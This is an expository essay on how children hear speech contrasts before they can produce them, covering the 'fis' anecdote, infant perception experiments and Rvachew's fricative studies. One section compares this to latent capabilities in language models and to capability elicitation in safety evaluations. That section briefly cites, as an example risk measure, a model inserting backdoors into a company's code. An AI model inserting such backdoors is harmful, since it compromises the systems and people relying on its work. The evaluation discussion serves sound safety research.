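# Perception before production in children's speech, and what it suggests about unexpressed abilities in language models

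## What it means to hear, store and say a speech contrast

In the fis phenomenon, a young child hears the difference between two speech sounds in adults' speech but does not make that difference when talking. The name comes from an incident that the psychologists Jean Berko and Roger Brown reported in 1960. A boy called his inflatable plastic fish a "fis". When adults asked him, "Is this your fis?", he said no. When they asked, "Is this your fish?", he answered, "Yes, my fis."

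Writers on child language usually cite the exchange to show that children understand more of a language than they can say. Taken alone, it supports only the narrower claim that this boy could tell an adult's "fis" from an adult's "fish" and knew which one an adult should use for the toy. It doesn't show why he kept saying "fis" himself, and linguists have several explanations for that.

### Why a child might say "fis"

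Poor tongue control may explain why some children say "s" for the "sh" in fish, which needs the tongue a little further back, but it can't explain every error of this kind. Smith (1973), in *The Acquisition of Phonology*, followed the speech of his son Amahl from the age of two years two months to four. Amahl said "puddle" for puzzle and "puggle" for puddle, so he could say "puddle" but used it for the wrong word. Smolensky (1996), in *On the Comprehension/Production Dilemma in Child Language*, takes another pair from the same study: "thick" for sick, and "fick" for thick. A child who says "thick" when he means sick can already make the "th" sound in that syllable, so a clumsy tongue does not explain why he says "fick" for thick. Smolensky adds that children can often easily imitate structures they avoid in their own speech.

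His alternative is that the child has a single grammar, which gives poor results in speaking and good ones in listening. In the theory he uses, Optimality Theory, a grammar is a ranked list of constraints, and the winning structure is the one that does least badly on the constraints at the top. Some constraints penalise difficult structures, such as a consonant at the end of a syllable. Others, the faithfulness constraints, penalise any mismatch between the stored word and the spoken one. Suppose a young child ranks the constraints against difficult structures higher. To say cat, the child starts from the stored word and compares ways of pronouncing it, and "ta" wins because it avoids the difficult parts. To understand an adult's "cat", the child starts from the sound and compares the stored words that might lie behind it. These candidates all share one pronunciation, difficult parts included,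 so the top constraints can't separate them. Faithfulness then decides, in favour of cat. With $H(s)$ for how well a structure $s$ satisfies the grammar:

$$\text{say}(w)=\arg\max_{s:\,\text{stored}(s)=w} H(s),\qquad \text{understand}(o)=\arg\max_{s:\,\text{spoken}(s)=o} H(s)$$

In Smolensky's account, hearing and saying use the same grammar but different sets of competitors. One grammar could therefore produce a gap between hearing and saying, which is all Smolensky set out to prove. Whether children have such a grammar is an empirical question.

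*Learning to Pronounce First Words in Three Languages* (Howard and Messum, 2014) argues that if children learned to speak by comparing their own sounds with those of adults, errors like "fis" would not last as long as they do. The child can hear the mismatch in other people's speech, and caregivers often point it out. *Creating the cognitive form of phonological units* (Messum and Howard, 2015) suggests that the child may normally "hear" what he intends to say and not what comes out. It cites an experiment in which MacDonald and colleagues altered how speakers heard their own voices as they talked. Toddlers of about two and a half did not adjust their speech in response, but children of about four did, though less effectively than adults. Messum and Howard propose that children learn which mouth movements count as which sounds when adults echo their babble back in well-formed speech, and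 that "fis" is left over from a pairing that the people around the child once accepted.

Amahl's behavior counts against the idea that children fail to notice their errors. When his father kept pressing him to say "jump", which he pronounced without the m, he replied, "Only Daddy can say 'jump'". After a year or more of saying "kip" for "quick", he announced one day, unprompted, that he could now say "quick".

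A child's stored form of a word may also differ from the adult form. Amahl usually replaced an initial "f" with "w", so finger and fork began with "w". But feather began with "t", his regular substitute for "s" at that stage, most likely because he had stored the word with an initial "s". He could also understand recordings of his own speech. On hearing "sert" he picked out shirt, but only while he still pronounced it that way himself. A child can evidently link both the adult pronunciation and his own to one word, so a boy who rejects "fis" from an adult may be objecting as much to the speaker as to the pronunciation. Alternatively, the boy's "fis" may have ended in a sound that differed measurably from his ordinary "s" but that adults heard as the same (a covert contrast).

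Priestly (1980), in *Homonymy in child phonology*, analyzed this anecdote and others like it using a scheme of eight types of phonetic episode, and concluded that they are less instructive than people often suppose. That seems fair, given how many possible explanations there are for this one short exchange.

### Terms

A phoneme is a speech sound that a language uses to distinguish words. Linguists write phonemes between slashes, so the first sound of "sick" is /s/ and the first sound of "thick" is /θ/. "Sick" and "thick" are a minimal pair, meaning two words that differ in only one phoneme. "Mouse" and "mouth" are another. Because the difference between /s/ and /θ/ distinguishes words in English, it is called a phonological contrast. Contrasts vary between languages. French has no /θ/, so a French speaker who lisps an /s/ says the same word oddly, while an English speaker who does so might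 say a different word.

Rvachew and Brosseau-Lapré (2018), in *Developmental Phonological Disorders*, a textbook for speech therapists, define speech perception as the construction of a sound-based representation of what someone says. A listener can use that representation to discriminate or identify sounds or words. Discrimination is telling two sounds apart, without having to name them or link them to words. A child who hears "sick, sick, sick, thick" and reacts to the change has discriminated /s/ from /θ/. Identification is assigning a heard sound or word to the right category, as when a child hears "mouth" and points to a picture of a mouth rather than a mouse. A child may pass the discrimination test and fail the identification test, since they can hear that two sounds differ without knowing which belongs in which word.

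A phonological representation is the stored knowledge of which sounds make up a word and how they differ from other sounds. Rvachew and Brosseau-Lapré hold that children build up this knowledge gradually, and that its categories are graded, with better and worse examples of each sound. If so, a child's stored form of "thick" could be precise enough to distinguish it from "kick" but not from "sick".

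Production accuracy is the share of a child's attempts at a sound that listeners judge correct. If a child tries twenty words that contain /θ/ and listeners accept five, accuracy on /θ/ is 25%. The measure depends on how listeners perceive the sound as well as how the child pronounces it.

### Four senses of knowing a contrast

"The child knows the contrast between /s/ and /θ/" can mean four things.

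1. The child hears a difference between the two sounds. A discrimination test bears on this.
2. The child stores the difference in words, so that sick and thick have separate entries in memory and the entries differ in the right place. Identification tests bear on this, and so does a child's rejection of a mispronounced word.
3. The child aims at the difference in speech. He is trying to say two different things, whatever comes out.
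4. The child produces the difference so that others hear it. Production accuracy measures this and nothing else.

The exchange about the toy fish is good evidence that the boy heard the difference between /s/ and "sh", and fair evidence that he stored it in that one word. The only evidence that he failed to produce the difference is what the adults heard. The exchange doesn't show which sound he was trying to make.

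The same child can score very differently on hearing speech contrasts and on producing them. *Speech processing and production in two-year-old children acquiring isiXhosa*, a study of two children learning a South African language, reports scores for a girl of two and a half. She told apart the words in all 12 closely related pairs she was given. Of the 16 pictures she could name with the right word, she pronounced 9 as an adult would, and she also got 9 of 16 when repeating words after someone else. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap between 100% and 56% does not measure how far her hearing was ahead of her speech.

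Smith's study has better evidence about storage. For a time Amahl began both "feet" and "window" with "w", so his speech showed one category where adults have two. When he learned to say "f", he began using it at about the same time in virtually all the words that begin with /f/ in adult English, and in none of those that begin with /w/. He wavered briefly between the two sounds, but only in the /f/ words. It is hard to see how he could have sorted the words so cleanly unless he had kept the two sets apart in memory while he was beginning both with "w".

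The four senses are also not stages that every child goes through in order. *Perception-production relationship in children with phonological disorder during speech therapy*, a 2026 paper, reviews findings that some children with a phonological disorder, a difficulty in acquiring speech sounds, perceive speech about as well as their peers. It also reviews findings that some children whose speech is developing normally pronounce sounds adequately but show unusual results on perception tests.

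### Abilities that a language model does not show

People who test language models have a related problem, because a model may be able to write things that it doesn't write when tested. A language model is a computer program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that continues a piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the model on large amounts of text. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same question can get different answers under ordinary settings.

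A model's ability at a task is seldom simply present or absent. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. Someone who asks once will almost certainly see it fail and may conclude that it can't solve the problem. But in a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

A latent capability is an ability that a model's present weights support but that its ordinary outputs do not show. The word "present" matters, because further training changes the weights and could put there an ability that was missing before. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out an ability a model already has. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government body that tests advanced models, lists several:

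- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into steps
- access to tools such as a command line or the internet
- several candidate answers, from which the evaluator or the software picks the best
- a surrounding program that guides the model through repeated rounds of work
- several copies of the model that criticise one another's answers

According to the institute, such techniques can improve performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Its definition covers methods that "unlock or enhance" latent abilities, but unlocking an ability is different from enhancing it. If a model can multiply large numbers correctly once it has a calculator, the combined system is more capable, but the model's weights may be no better at multiplication than before.

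The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and the best performance that reasonable elicitation would obtain from it. Nobody can observe that best performance directly. If a model scores 30% on a test with a plain prompt and 55% with a better one, the first measurement had a gap of at least 25 points, and a more effective method might reveal a larger one.

This matters for safety because evaluators want to use their tests to set a limit on risk. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk once it is in use, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) it inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator picks the measure, builds a similar but safer task, elicits the model's best performance on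 it, and extrapolates to the risk. But a test result by itself is a lower bound, since it shows only that the model can do at least this much. It becomes an upper bound only if we also assume that the elicitation drew out nearly all of the model's ability on the task.

Developers rely heavily on that assumption in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), these arguments often take as a premise that if a model does not demonstrate a capability in evaluations, it probably can't do harm with it. But *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models in many cases, sometimes long after release. An evaluator who stops too early may therefore approve a model for uses in which someone more persistent will find the dangerous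 ability.

Crediting a model with an ability it lacks is also misleading, and easy to do. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Training on a thousand worked solutions may teach a model the skill that the evaluator meant to uncover. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations, may find information that the model never uses when it answers. A developer who treats such results as proof of an ability may restrict a harmless model or rely on a model for work it can't do.

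The first question is how early and how fully children represent a contrast such as /s/ and /θ/ before they can produce it. The second is whether this gap between hearing and saying is a useful analogy for language models that register, recognise or occasionally produce more than they normally express. In practice, the second question includes what each method of closing the gap can prove about the presumed ability.

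## What infants and toddlers hear before they can speak

A one-month-old can't point to a picture or say whether two syllables are the same. But babies get bored with repetition, and they can learn that doing something makes a sound louder or a toy appear. Psychologists use both facts to find out which speech sounds a baby can tell apart.

### How to test a baby

In one method, the baby sucks on a dummy containing a pressure sensor. In *Speech Perception in Infants* (1971), Eimas, Siqueland and colleagues first measured how often each baby sucked hard. Then they played a repeated syllable that got louder as the baby sucked faster, reaching full volume at two hard sucks a second. Babies typically suck faster at first to hear the syllable, then slow down as the novelty wears off, which psychologists call habituation. Once a baby's rate had dropped by at least 20% for two minutes running, the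 researchers switched to a second syllable, while a control group kept hearing the first. If the babies who hear a new syllable speed up, or slow down less than the controls, they have noticed the change.

Looking-time experiments work on the same principle. The baby watches a screen while a syllable plays, and the experimenter repeats this until the baby looks away sooner than before, then changes the sound. If babies look longer at the screen after a change than after no change, they can tell the two sounds apart. Parents hold the baby on their lap and listen to music through headphones so that they can't react to the change and cue the baby.

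Older babies can do a head-turn test. An assistant keeps the baby's attention with small toys while a syllable repeats from a loudspeaker off to one side. When the syllable changes, a toy animal lights up and moves inside a dark box by the loudspeaker. After a few rounds, the baby hears the change and turns towards the box before the animal moves.

These methods are much better at showing that babies can hear a difference than at showing that they can't. A baby who doesn't react may have heard the change but been uninterested or tired. All three methods test only whether babies can tell sounds apart, not whether they can identify them.

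### /b/ and /p/ at one month

At the start of an English word, /b/ and /p/ differ mainly in voice onset time, the delay between the lips opening and the vocal cords starting to vibrate. Adults hear a synthetic syllable as "ba" if the delay is under about 25 milliseconds and as "pa" if it is longer. Eimas and colleagues used syllables with delays from −20 to +80 milliseconds, in steps of 20 (a negative number means that the voice starts before the lips open). They tested babies aged one month and four months. In each age group, eight babies heard a change from +20 to +40, which crosses the adult boundary. Another eight heard a change of the same size on one side of the boundary, either from −20 to 0 or from +60 to +80, and ten heard no change.

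At both ages, the babies who heard a change across the boundary sucked faster afterwards. Their recovery was reliably greater than that of the other two groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. Adults similarly discriminate well between categories and poorly within them, a pattern known as categorical perception. One-month-olds have heard little speech and have hardly ever made these sounds, so Eimas and colleagues suggested that the ability might be part of our biological makeup.

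Few researchers now draw so strong a conclusion, and the review *Advancements in phonetics in the 21st century* (Johnson and White, 2025) explains why. Chinchillas and quail responded to human speech contrasts much as infants did, so the boundary probably reflects how animal hearing works in general. The infant tests also measured only discrimination, while categorical perception requires evidence that the listener assigns the sounds to categories. The tests do still show that babies can hear the difference between "ba" and "pa" long before they can say either.

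### Losing foreign contrasts

If babies start out hearing many contrasts, they might also hear ones that their parents' language doesn't use. Werker and Tees (1984), in *Cross-language speech perception*, tested this by checking whether babies turned their heads when a consonant changed. Hindi has two consonants that English speakers usually hear as "t", one made with the tongue against the teeth and one with it curled back. Thompson, a Salish language of British Columbia, has two that English speakers usually hear as "k", one made further back in the mouth than the other. To pass, a baby from an English-speaking home had to respond correctly to eight changes out of ten. The researchers counted a failure only if the same baby passed an English contrast, "ba" and "da", both before and after the failed test.

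At six to eight months, 11 of 12 babies passed on the Hindi contrast and 8 of 10 on the Thompson one. At eight to ten months, 8 of 12 passed on the Hindi contrast and 8 of 14 on the Thompson. By ten to twelve months, only 2 of 10 and 1 of 10 did. Only 3 of 10 English-speaking adults passed on the Thompson contrast, while all five Thompson-speaking adults did.

Many of the oldest babies dropped out, often because they wanted to visit the toy animal, which could have distorted the comparison. So Werker and Tees followed six cooperative babies through all three ages. All six passed both foreign contrasts at six to eight months, and none passed either at ten to twelve months, though they could still tell "ba" from "da". Three babies of eleven or twelve months from Hindi- or Thompson-speaking homes passed the contrast from their own language. The sample is very small, but it suggests that the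 decline depends on which language a baby hears, not just on age. *Phonetic perceptual reorganization across the first year of life* (2024) reviews the finding and later replications and extensions.

People keep some ability to hear contrasts between foreign speech sounds as they grow up, so "loss" is too strong a word. Polka, Rvachew and Mattock point out in *Experiential Influences on Speech Perception and Speech Production in Infancy* that adults discriminate foreign contrasts about as well as native ones when the task is made easier. Babies from English-speaking homes also continue to hear some foreign contrasts, such as one between Zulu clicks. Experience can improve perception as well as narrow it. English speakers got better at telling /d/ from /ð/, the first sound of "then", between about one and four years of age, and improved further by adulthood. French speakers, whose language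 lacks /ð/, showed no such change.

One result in the same review is directly relevant to /s/ and /θ/, which are fricatives (consonants made by forcing air through a narrow gap). Infants learning English got worse with age at telling /s/ from /z/, although English uses both. So what holds for "ba" and "pa" at one month may not hold for every fricative.

### Using the difference to learn a word

To learn that one toy is a "bih" and another is a "dih", a child must not only hear the difference between the sounds but also store it in the two words. Stager and Werker (1997), in *Infants listen for more phonetic detail in speech perception than in word-learning*, tested whether 14-month-olds could do this. They showed infants one moving clay object while a voice repeated "bih" and another while it repeated "dih", until the infants lost interest. Then they presented one pairing as before and one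 with the names switched. Infants who had learned the names should look longer at the switched pairing.

They did not, so Stager and Werker ran simpler versions to find out why. Werker, Fennell and colleagues later repeated the original task in *Infants' Ability to Learn Phonetically Similar Words* (2002), with longer trials and objects that looked less alike. The table gives average looking times from both papers.

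| Study | Task | Age | Infants | Same pairing | Changed pairing | Noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stager and Werker | Two objects, "bih" and "dih" | 14 months | 64 | 6.1 s | 6.6 s | No |
| Stager and Werker | One object, "bih" or "dih" | 14 months | 16 | 7.1 s | 6.9 s | No |
| Stager and Werker | One object, "bih" or "dih" | 8 months | 16 | 6.4 s | 8.2 s | Yes |
| Stager and Werker | One object, "lif" or "neem" | 14 months | 16 | 8.0 s | 12.4 s | Yes |
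| Stager and Werker | Checkerboard, "bih" or "dih" | 14 months | 16 | 5.0 s | 7.1 s | Yes |
| Werker and colleagues | Two objects, "bih" and "dih" | 14 months | 16 | 8.7 s | 8.5 s | No |
| Werker and colleagues | Two objects, "bih" and "dih" | 17 months | 16 | 8.5 s | 11.7 s | Yes |
| Werker and colleagues | Two objects, "bih" and "dih" | 20 months | 16 | 9.6 s | 12.5 s | Yes |

The 14-month-olds could hear the difference between "bih" and "dih", since they told them apart easily when the screen showed a checkerboard, which doesn't look like a thing that could have a name. Their success with "lif" and "neem" rules out a general failure to cope with the procedure. They could not notice a small difference in sound while they were attending to a nameable object. The eight-month-olds probably succeeded because they weren't yet trying to learn a word and could simply listen. Stager and Werker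 suggest that linking a sound to a meaning takes so much of a 14-month-old's capacity that the child misses fine detail.

Werker and colleagues also asked parents which words their children knew. Among the 14-month-olds, those who said more words did better on the task (correlation 0.66, excluding one outlier). The 20-month-olds showed no such relation. This fits the idea that children just starting to learn words have less attention to spare, but the 14-month correlation is only a rough guide because it comes from fifteen infants, and another 24 of that age did not finish or provide usable data.

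### An easier test

The 14-month-olds may have learned more than the test could show. To find out, Yoshida, Fennell and colleagues (2009), in *Fourteen-month-old infants learn similar-sounding words*, changed only the test. They taught 14-month-olds "bin" and "din" in the usual way, then put both objects on the screen at once, named one, and measured where the infants looked.

Infants looked at the correct object 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect was statistically reliable but small, and it came entirely from the first four trials, which averaged 56.8%, compared with 49.4% in the last four. But the measure is not very sensitive. Even for familiar words such as "dog" that parents said their child understood, infants looked at the right picture only 58% of the time.

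Yoshida and colleagues use an example to explain how the same infants could fail one test and pass the other. Suppose an infant is only 60% certain that the "bin" object's name starts with a "b" rather than a "d". The infant is then 60% sure the name is wrong when a voice calls the object "din", and 40% sure it is wrong when the voice says "bin". If an infant has to be, say, 70% sure that a name is wrong to be surprised, neither trial is surprising and looking times are equal. With two objects on screen, the infant only has to choose the better match, and 60% certainty is enough for that. For a familiar word, certainty might be 75%, which is enough to pass either test.

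On this account the 14-month-olds had stored the difference, but weakly. Yoshida and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the infants hadn't yet learned the general rule that swapping "b" for "d" makes a different word. A child without this rule may still have heard "ball" often enough to know that nobody calls it a "doll". But the child would find "din" an odd way to say "bin", not a wrong one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that failing the harder test is poor evidence that a child has stored nothing. The same problem arises when a language model fails one version of a test and passes an easier one.

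### Mispronouncing familiar words

Testing children on familiar words avoids the problem of learning under pressure, since they have had months to store those words. In *Spoken word recognition and lexical representation in very young children*, Swingley and Aslin (2000) showed children of 18 to 23 months two pictures and played a sentence that named one of them. The word was either pronounced correctly or had one sound replaced by a similar one, such as "vaby" for "baby". The children's eye movements showed that they recognised both versions, but recognised the mispronounced one significantly less well.

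Children did worse with "vaby" than with "baby", which suggests they had stored more than a rough outline of the word. The effect was unrelated to their age or to how many words they said. This counts against an older theory that children add detail only as they learn more words that might be confused with each other, because that theory predicts a larger effect in children with bigger vocabularies. Studies that Yoshida and colleagues review found that 14-month-olds are also sensitive to mispronunciations of familiar words, even though infants fail to learn "bih" and "dih" at that age.

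But the children still looked at the baby when they heard "vaby". With two familiar objects on the screen, that may have been their only sensible choice. In a 2008 study, Katherine White and James Morgan gave children of about nineteen months another option by pairing each familiar object with one they had never seen, so that an odd-sounding word could be the name of the new object. They also varied how much the mispronunciation differed from the real word. Changing "bottle" to "dottle", for example, changes only where in the mouth the first consonant is made. "Tottle" also removes the voicing, and "sottle" turns the consonant into a fricative as well. The more of these features they changed, the less the children treated the word as the name of the familiar object. *Subsegmental cues to vowel mispronunciation detection* (2012) takes this as evidence that children store the features of consonants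 within words, and tests the same idea with vowels.

The graded response suggests that toddlers store words in a good deal of detail, though it is less clear in what form. A child who stores "bottle" as a string of distinct consonants and vowels could respond this way, but so could one who stores roughly how the whole word sounds and judges how much a new version differs from it.

### Hearing contrasts without having categories

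In *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021) propose that babies may first learn which differences between sounds are worth attending to, which is simpler than learning phonetic categories. A phonetic category is a mental grouping that corresponds roughly to one consonant or vowel of a language. The usual explanation of what Werker and Tees found is that babies learn these categories in their first year, and that the categories then change what they hear.

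Imagine that each sound has just two measurable properties, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that the perceived distance between sounds $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{w_1(a_1-b_1)^2+w_2(a_2-b_2)^2}$$

where the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ reflect how much each property counts. If the speech around a baby varies little in $x_2$, learning might reduce $w_2$ from 1 to 0.04. Two sounds that differ by 5 units in $x_2$ alone would then seem only 1 unit apart, and the baby might stop reacting to the change. Nothing in this process sorts sounds into groups. Feldman and colleagues call it perceptual space learning and expect the real version to be more complicated, but even this one would produce a decline like the one Werker and Tees found.

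The main evidence against the idea that babies learn sound categories by their first birthday concerns timing. If they did, they should show sharper boundaries when they identify sounds, and they should increasingly find it easier to tell apart sounds from different categories than sounds within one category. The few studies that have tested identification in infants learning English found very shallow boundaries. A meta-analysis found no sign that the advantage across the boundary between "ba" and "pa" grows over the first year. However, one study of infants learning French found a change between four and eight months in the direction that category learning would predict.

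Older research found that babies who learn to turn their heads for a contrast in one person's voice can carry it over to new voices, which looks a lot like having a category. Feldman and colleagues reply that the babies may be learning the grouping during the experiment, because they get to see the toy animal as a reward. In an early study of this kind, babies at first also turned their heads when the speaker or pitch changed, but did so less as the session went on. Feldman and colleagues present their account as a serious alternative to the standard one and don't claim to have refuted it.

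It is unclear how infants could learn phoneme categories in their first year. Linguists find the phonemes of a language by looking for minimal pairs such as "pig" and "big", but Johnson and White note that babies probably know too few words at that age to do the same. Researchers once hoped that the statistics of the sounds infants hear would be enough. In one experiment, infants who heard mostly sounds from the two ends of a range became more sensitive to the difference between the two ends than infants who heard mostly sounds from the middle. Researchers have since become less enthusiastic about this as a complete solution. Forming categories later would solve the problem, because children could then use the meanings of the many words they know.

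So a two-year-old could notice that an adult has said "fis" for "fish" without having separate, adult-like categories for the two final sounds.

### Categories that keep changing

Children's categories do seem to keep developing long after this. In a typical identification test, the listener hears syllables at equal steps between "ba" and "pa" and says which each one is. With $v$ for the voice onset time in milliseconds and $v_0$ for the boundary, a common way to describe the answers is

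$$P(\text{"pa"})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(v-v_0)}}$$

where a larger $k$ means a steeper boundary. Ten milliseconds past the boundary, a listener with $k=0.5$ answers "pa" 99% of the time, and one with $k=0.1$ only 73%. According to Feldman and colleagues, boundaries get steeper between the ages of three and seven, and in some studies six- and seven-year-olds still differ from adults. Part of this is surely that older children are better at taking tests. But the amount of improvement also depends on which sounds and which acoustic cues the researchers use, and general skill at tests wouldn't explain that.

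*Auditory acuity to vowels is more refined in adulthood compared to childhood* (Polsterer, Hoekzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of older children. In one study of children aged nine to fourteen, the older children had a narrower boundary between "r" and "w". Another followed 225 children between six and twelve and let them answer on a scale instead of choosing one of two sounds. Their answers became more gradual with age because they got better at hearing small differences within a category. The two findings may be compatible, because a child who has to choose between "ba" and "pa" can produce a shallow response curve just by answering inconsistently. The "sharpening" seen with age may therefore be partly due to children answering more consistently.

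Polsterer and colleagues recorded 49 Dutch children aged six to eleven and 45 adults saying the word "deur" (door). They then raised one resonance of the vowel by varying amounts and asked whether two versions sounded the same. On average, adults needed a difference of 33% to hear it, and children needed 49%. Older children did no better than younger ones. The test began with a difference of about 50%, so the average child finished about where the test started, and some children may have struggled with the task more than with the sounds.

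### How far hearing runs ahead of speech

Published norms for the age at which English-speaking children master /s/ range from about four to about eight years, depending on the study and how strictly listeners judge. Children usually master /θ/ later, at about six or after. None of the infant experiments above tested /s/ against /θ/, so any estimate of how long perception precedes production for this pair has to rely on results for other contrasts.

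If /s/ is typical, children can hear the relevant difference within their first year, at least three years before they reliably produce it. By 14 to 23 months they store this kind of detail in familiar words, at least two years, and possibly more than six, before they master the sound. By 17 months they can use a small difference between consonants to learn two new words in a few minutes, at least in a laboratory. But adult-like boundaries between sounds develop much later, and a five-year-old who says /s/ correctly may still identify unclear examples of it less consistently than an adult. These findings are averages for children whose speech is developing as expected, so they can't be used to judge how well a particular child who says "thick" for "sick" hears the difference.

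## Rvachew's studies of children who mispronounce fricatives

In 1980 the speech researcher John Locke complained that nobody could say much about how children with speech errors hear speech, because "efficient perception measures have not been in general use". He doubted that therapists should try to answer questions that researchers had not yet asked properly in the laboratory. Rvachew, in *Clinical Application of Computer-Driven Methods for the Assessment and Treatment*, quotes him and adds that such criticism had led therapists to largely ignore how their clients heard speech.

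According to Hearnshaw and colleagues (2023), earlier researchers had looked for a general weakness in hearing speech, while Locke proposed that children might have trouble hearing only the sounds they mispronounce. If so, a test that mixes many contrasts could miss the problem. A child who says "thick" for "sick" may have no difficulty telling "ba" from "pa", so a fair test for that child has to contrast /s/ with /θ/, the sound the child uses in its place.

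A fair test also needs repetition. A child who points at random to one of two pictures gets four out of four right about 6% of the time, but gets at least 13 out of 16 right only about 1% of the time. Repetition is less useful if the word sounds different each time, and a therapist reading aloud can't say a word identically twice, so Rvachew argues for synthetic or digitally altered speech, which lets the tester control exactly how two words differ. It also helps if the child can answer by pointing, since a spoken answer would depend on pronunciation as well as hearing.

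### "Sick" or "thick"

Susan Rvachew, then a graduate student at the University of Calgary, and her supervisor Donald Jamieson published a test of this kind in 1989. They synthesised a series of seven words that changed in steps from "seat" to "sheet", and another seven that changed from "sick" to "thick". Each listener heard every word in a series 16 times, 112 presentations in all, and pointed to one of two pictures after each. Adults, five-year-olds with normal speech and five-year-olds with speech errors heard the "seat" to "sheet" series. For the "sick" to "thick" series, the corresponding groups of children were seven-year-olds.

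The children with normal speech were less consistent than the adults but clearly sorted each series into two words. Some of the children with speech errors did much the same. Others couldn't sort the words at all, and either put every version in the /s/ category or answered more or less at random.

Because this is an identification test, a child who always points to "sick" may still hear a difference between the two ends of the series. Random answers are even harder to interpret, because a child who has stopped paying attention also answers randomly.

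Rvachew and Jamieson concluded that the children's difficulty was specific to the sound they mispronounced or the sound they put in its place. They also thought their results favoured the view that poor perception causes or contributes to the speech error. The evidence for that second conclusion is weaker, because they compared hearing and speech at only one point in each child's life, and a child who has said "thick" for "sick" for years might have come to accept that pronunciation as a result. Poor perception also can't explain the errors of the children who sorted the words normally. Jamieson and Rvachew (1994), in *Perception, production and training of new consonant contrasts in children*, claim only that a subset of children with such errors have a corresponding problem in perception.

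### Three groups, or three patterns

Rvachew's work has divided these children into three groups in more than one way, and the versions differ on an important point. One version comes from Ohberg's 2006 master's thesis, *Articulatory, Perceptual, and Phonological Determinants of Accurate Production of /s/*, which Rvachew supervised at McGill University. Ohberg writes that the participants in the 1989 study fell into three groups: poor perception and poor production, good perception and poor production, and good perception and good production. None had poor perception and good production.

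Rvachew's own later summary sorts errors instead of children. For a given contrast, she writes, three patterns may occur:

- both sounds are absent from the child's system
- both sounds belong to a single category in the child's system
- both sounds exist in the child's system, but the child tells them apart by nonstandard acoustic cues

She adds that in all three patterns the child's perception of the contrast corresponds to the child's articulation of it.

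A child who sorts "sick" and "thick" like other seven-year-olds but says "thick" for both would belong in Ohberg's group with good perception and poor production, but has no obvious place in Rvachew's list. The nearest fit is the pattern with nonstandard cues, in which a child might make a real difference that adults miss (a covert contrast). But a child who also listened for nonstandard cues should do badly on synthetic words that differ in the standard ones. Rvachew's summary also includes a child who doesn't fit, a participant in a training study who mispronounced a fricative yet identified the test syllables accurately before training began. It seems safer to treat her three patterns as a description of some children's errors than as a rule that hearing and saying always match.

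Secondary accounts also credit Rvachew with a three-stage sequence in which a child is at first unaware of the contrast and says both sounds alike, then knows the contrast and makes a difference that adults can't hear, and finally makes one that they can. The order is plausible, but on this evidence it is an inference from comparing different children, because neither Rvachew and Jamieson in 1989 nor Ohberg followed children over time.

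Ohberg cites one study that followed children over time. In it, Rvachew found that speech perception before kindergarten explained 8% of the variation in children's articulation a year later, after accounting for their initial articulation. This supports the idea that better perception tends to come before better speech, but it doesn't show whether there are distinct stages.

### A game about a girl called Sue

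Synthetic words give the tester control, but they cover only one error at a time, and children mispronounce /s/ in many ways. Rvachew's computer game SAILS (Speech Assessment and Interactive Learning System) instead uses recordings of adults and children. In the version for /s/, the child hears a word over headphones and points to a picture of a girl called Sue if the word was "Sue", or to an X if it was not. Half the recordings are correct pronunciations.

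The game has three levels, each with ten recordings. At level 1, the wrong versions replace the /s/ with a very different consonant, as in "too" or "chew". At level 2, they replace it with another fricative, as in "shoe". At level 3, they contain a distorted /s/, such as one made with air escaping over the sides of the tongue.

A child who accepts "shoe" as a pronunciation of "Sue" has stored the name in less detail than a child who rejects it. SAILS therefore tests what a child has stored about a word as well as what the child can hear.

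### What Ohberg measured

Ohberg wanted to know what separates children who say /s/ well from children who don't. She considered three possible factors: how well they hear it, how well they control their mouths, and how well they know that it contrasts with /θ/. She recruited 69 children from daycares and schools and kept 48, aged from four years three months to seven years two months. She excluded five who scored below the 16th percentile on a standard articulation test, and most of the others because of background noise in their recordings. All 48 who remained had speech within the normal range for their age.

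Each child played SAILS on two visits and gave 60 answers in total. Scores averaged 71% and ranged from 53% to 87%. A child who guessed throughout would score 50% on average, and above 62% less than one time in twenty, so most of the children did better than chance, but not by much.

Ohberg measured the children's control of their mouths by asking them to repeat "papapa", "tatata", "kakaka" and "pataka" as fast as they could. They managed about 4.5 syllables a second.

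In the production test, each child named a picture of a sick boy ten times and a picture of a thin pencil ten times. Ohberg judged how many of the ten /s/ sounds were correct. The average was 66%, with some children at 0% and some at 100%. In 92% of the errors, the child said /θ/ or an /s/ with the tongue too close to the teeth. A second listener checked ten of the children and agreed with her on 83% of the sounds, so the score that the other measures were meant to predict was fairly noisy.

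She also measured the sounds acoustically. The most useful property was the centroid, the average frequency of the hiss, weighted by how strong each frequency is. The centroid averaged 11,226 hertz for /s/ and 12,007 hertz for /θ/. The children's /s/ lasted longer, 214 milliseconds compared with 164 for /θ/. But these are averages over 48 children, and an individual child's /s/ and /θ/ might overlap completely.

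### How far apart a child's two sounds are

To measure the overlap, Ohberg used a quantity called d(a), from the mathematics of signal detection. For the centroid it is

$$d_{(a)}=\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(m_{\theta}-m_{s})}{\sqrt{v_{\theta}+v_{s}}}$$

where $m_{\theta}$ and $m_{s}$ are the child's average centroids for the two sounds and $v_{\theta}$ and $v_{s}$ are their variances (the squares of the standard deviations). A child gets a high value by keeping the averages far apart, by producing each sound consistently, or both.

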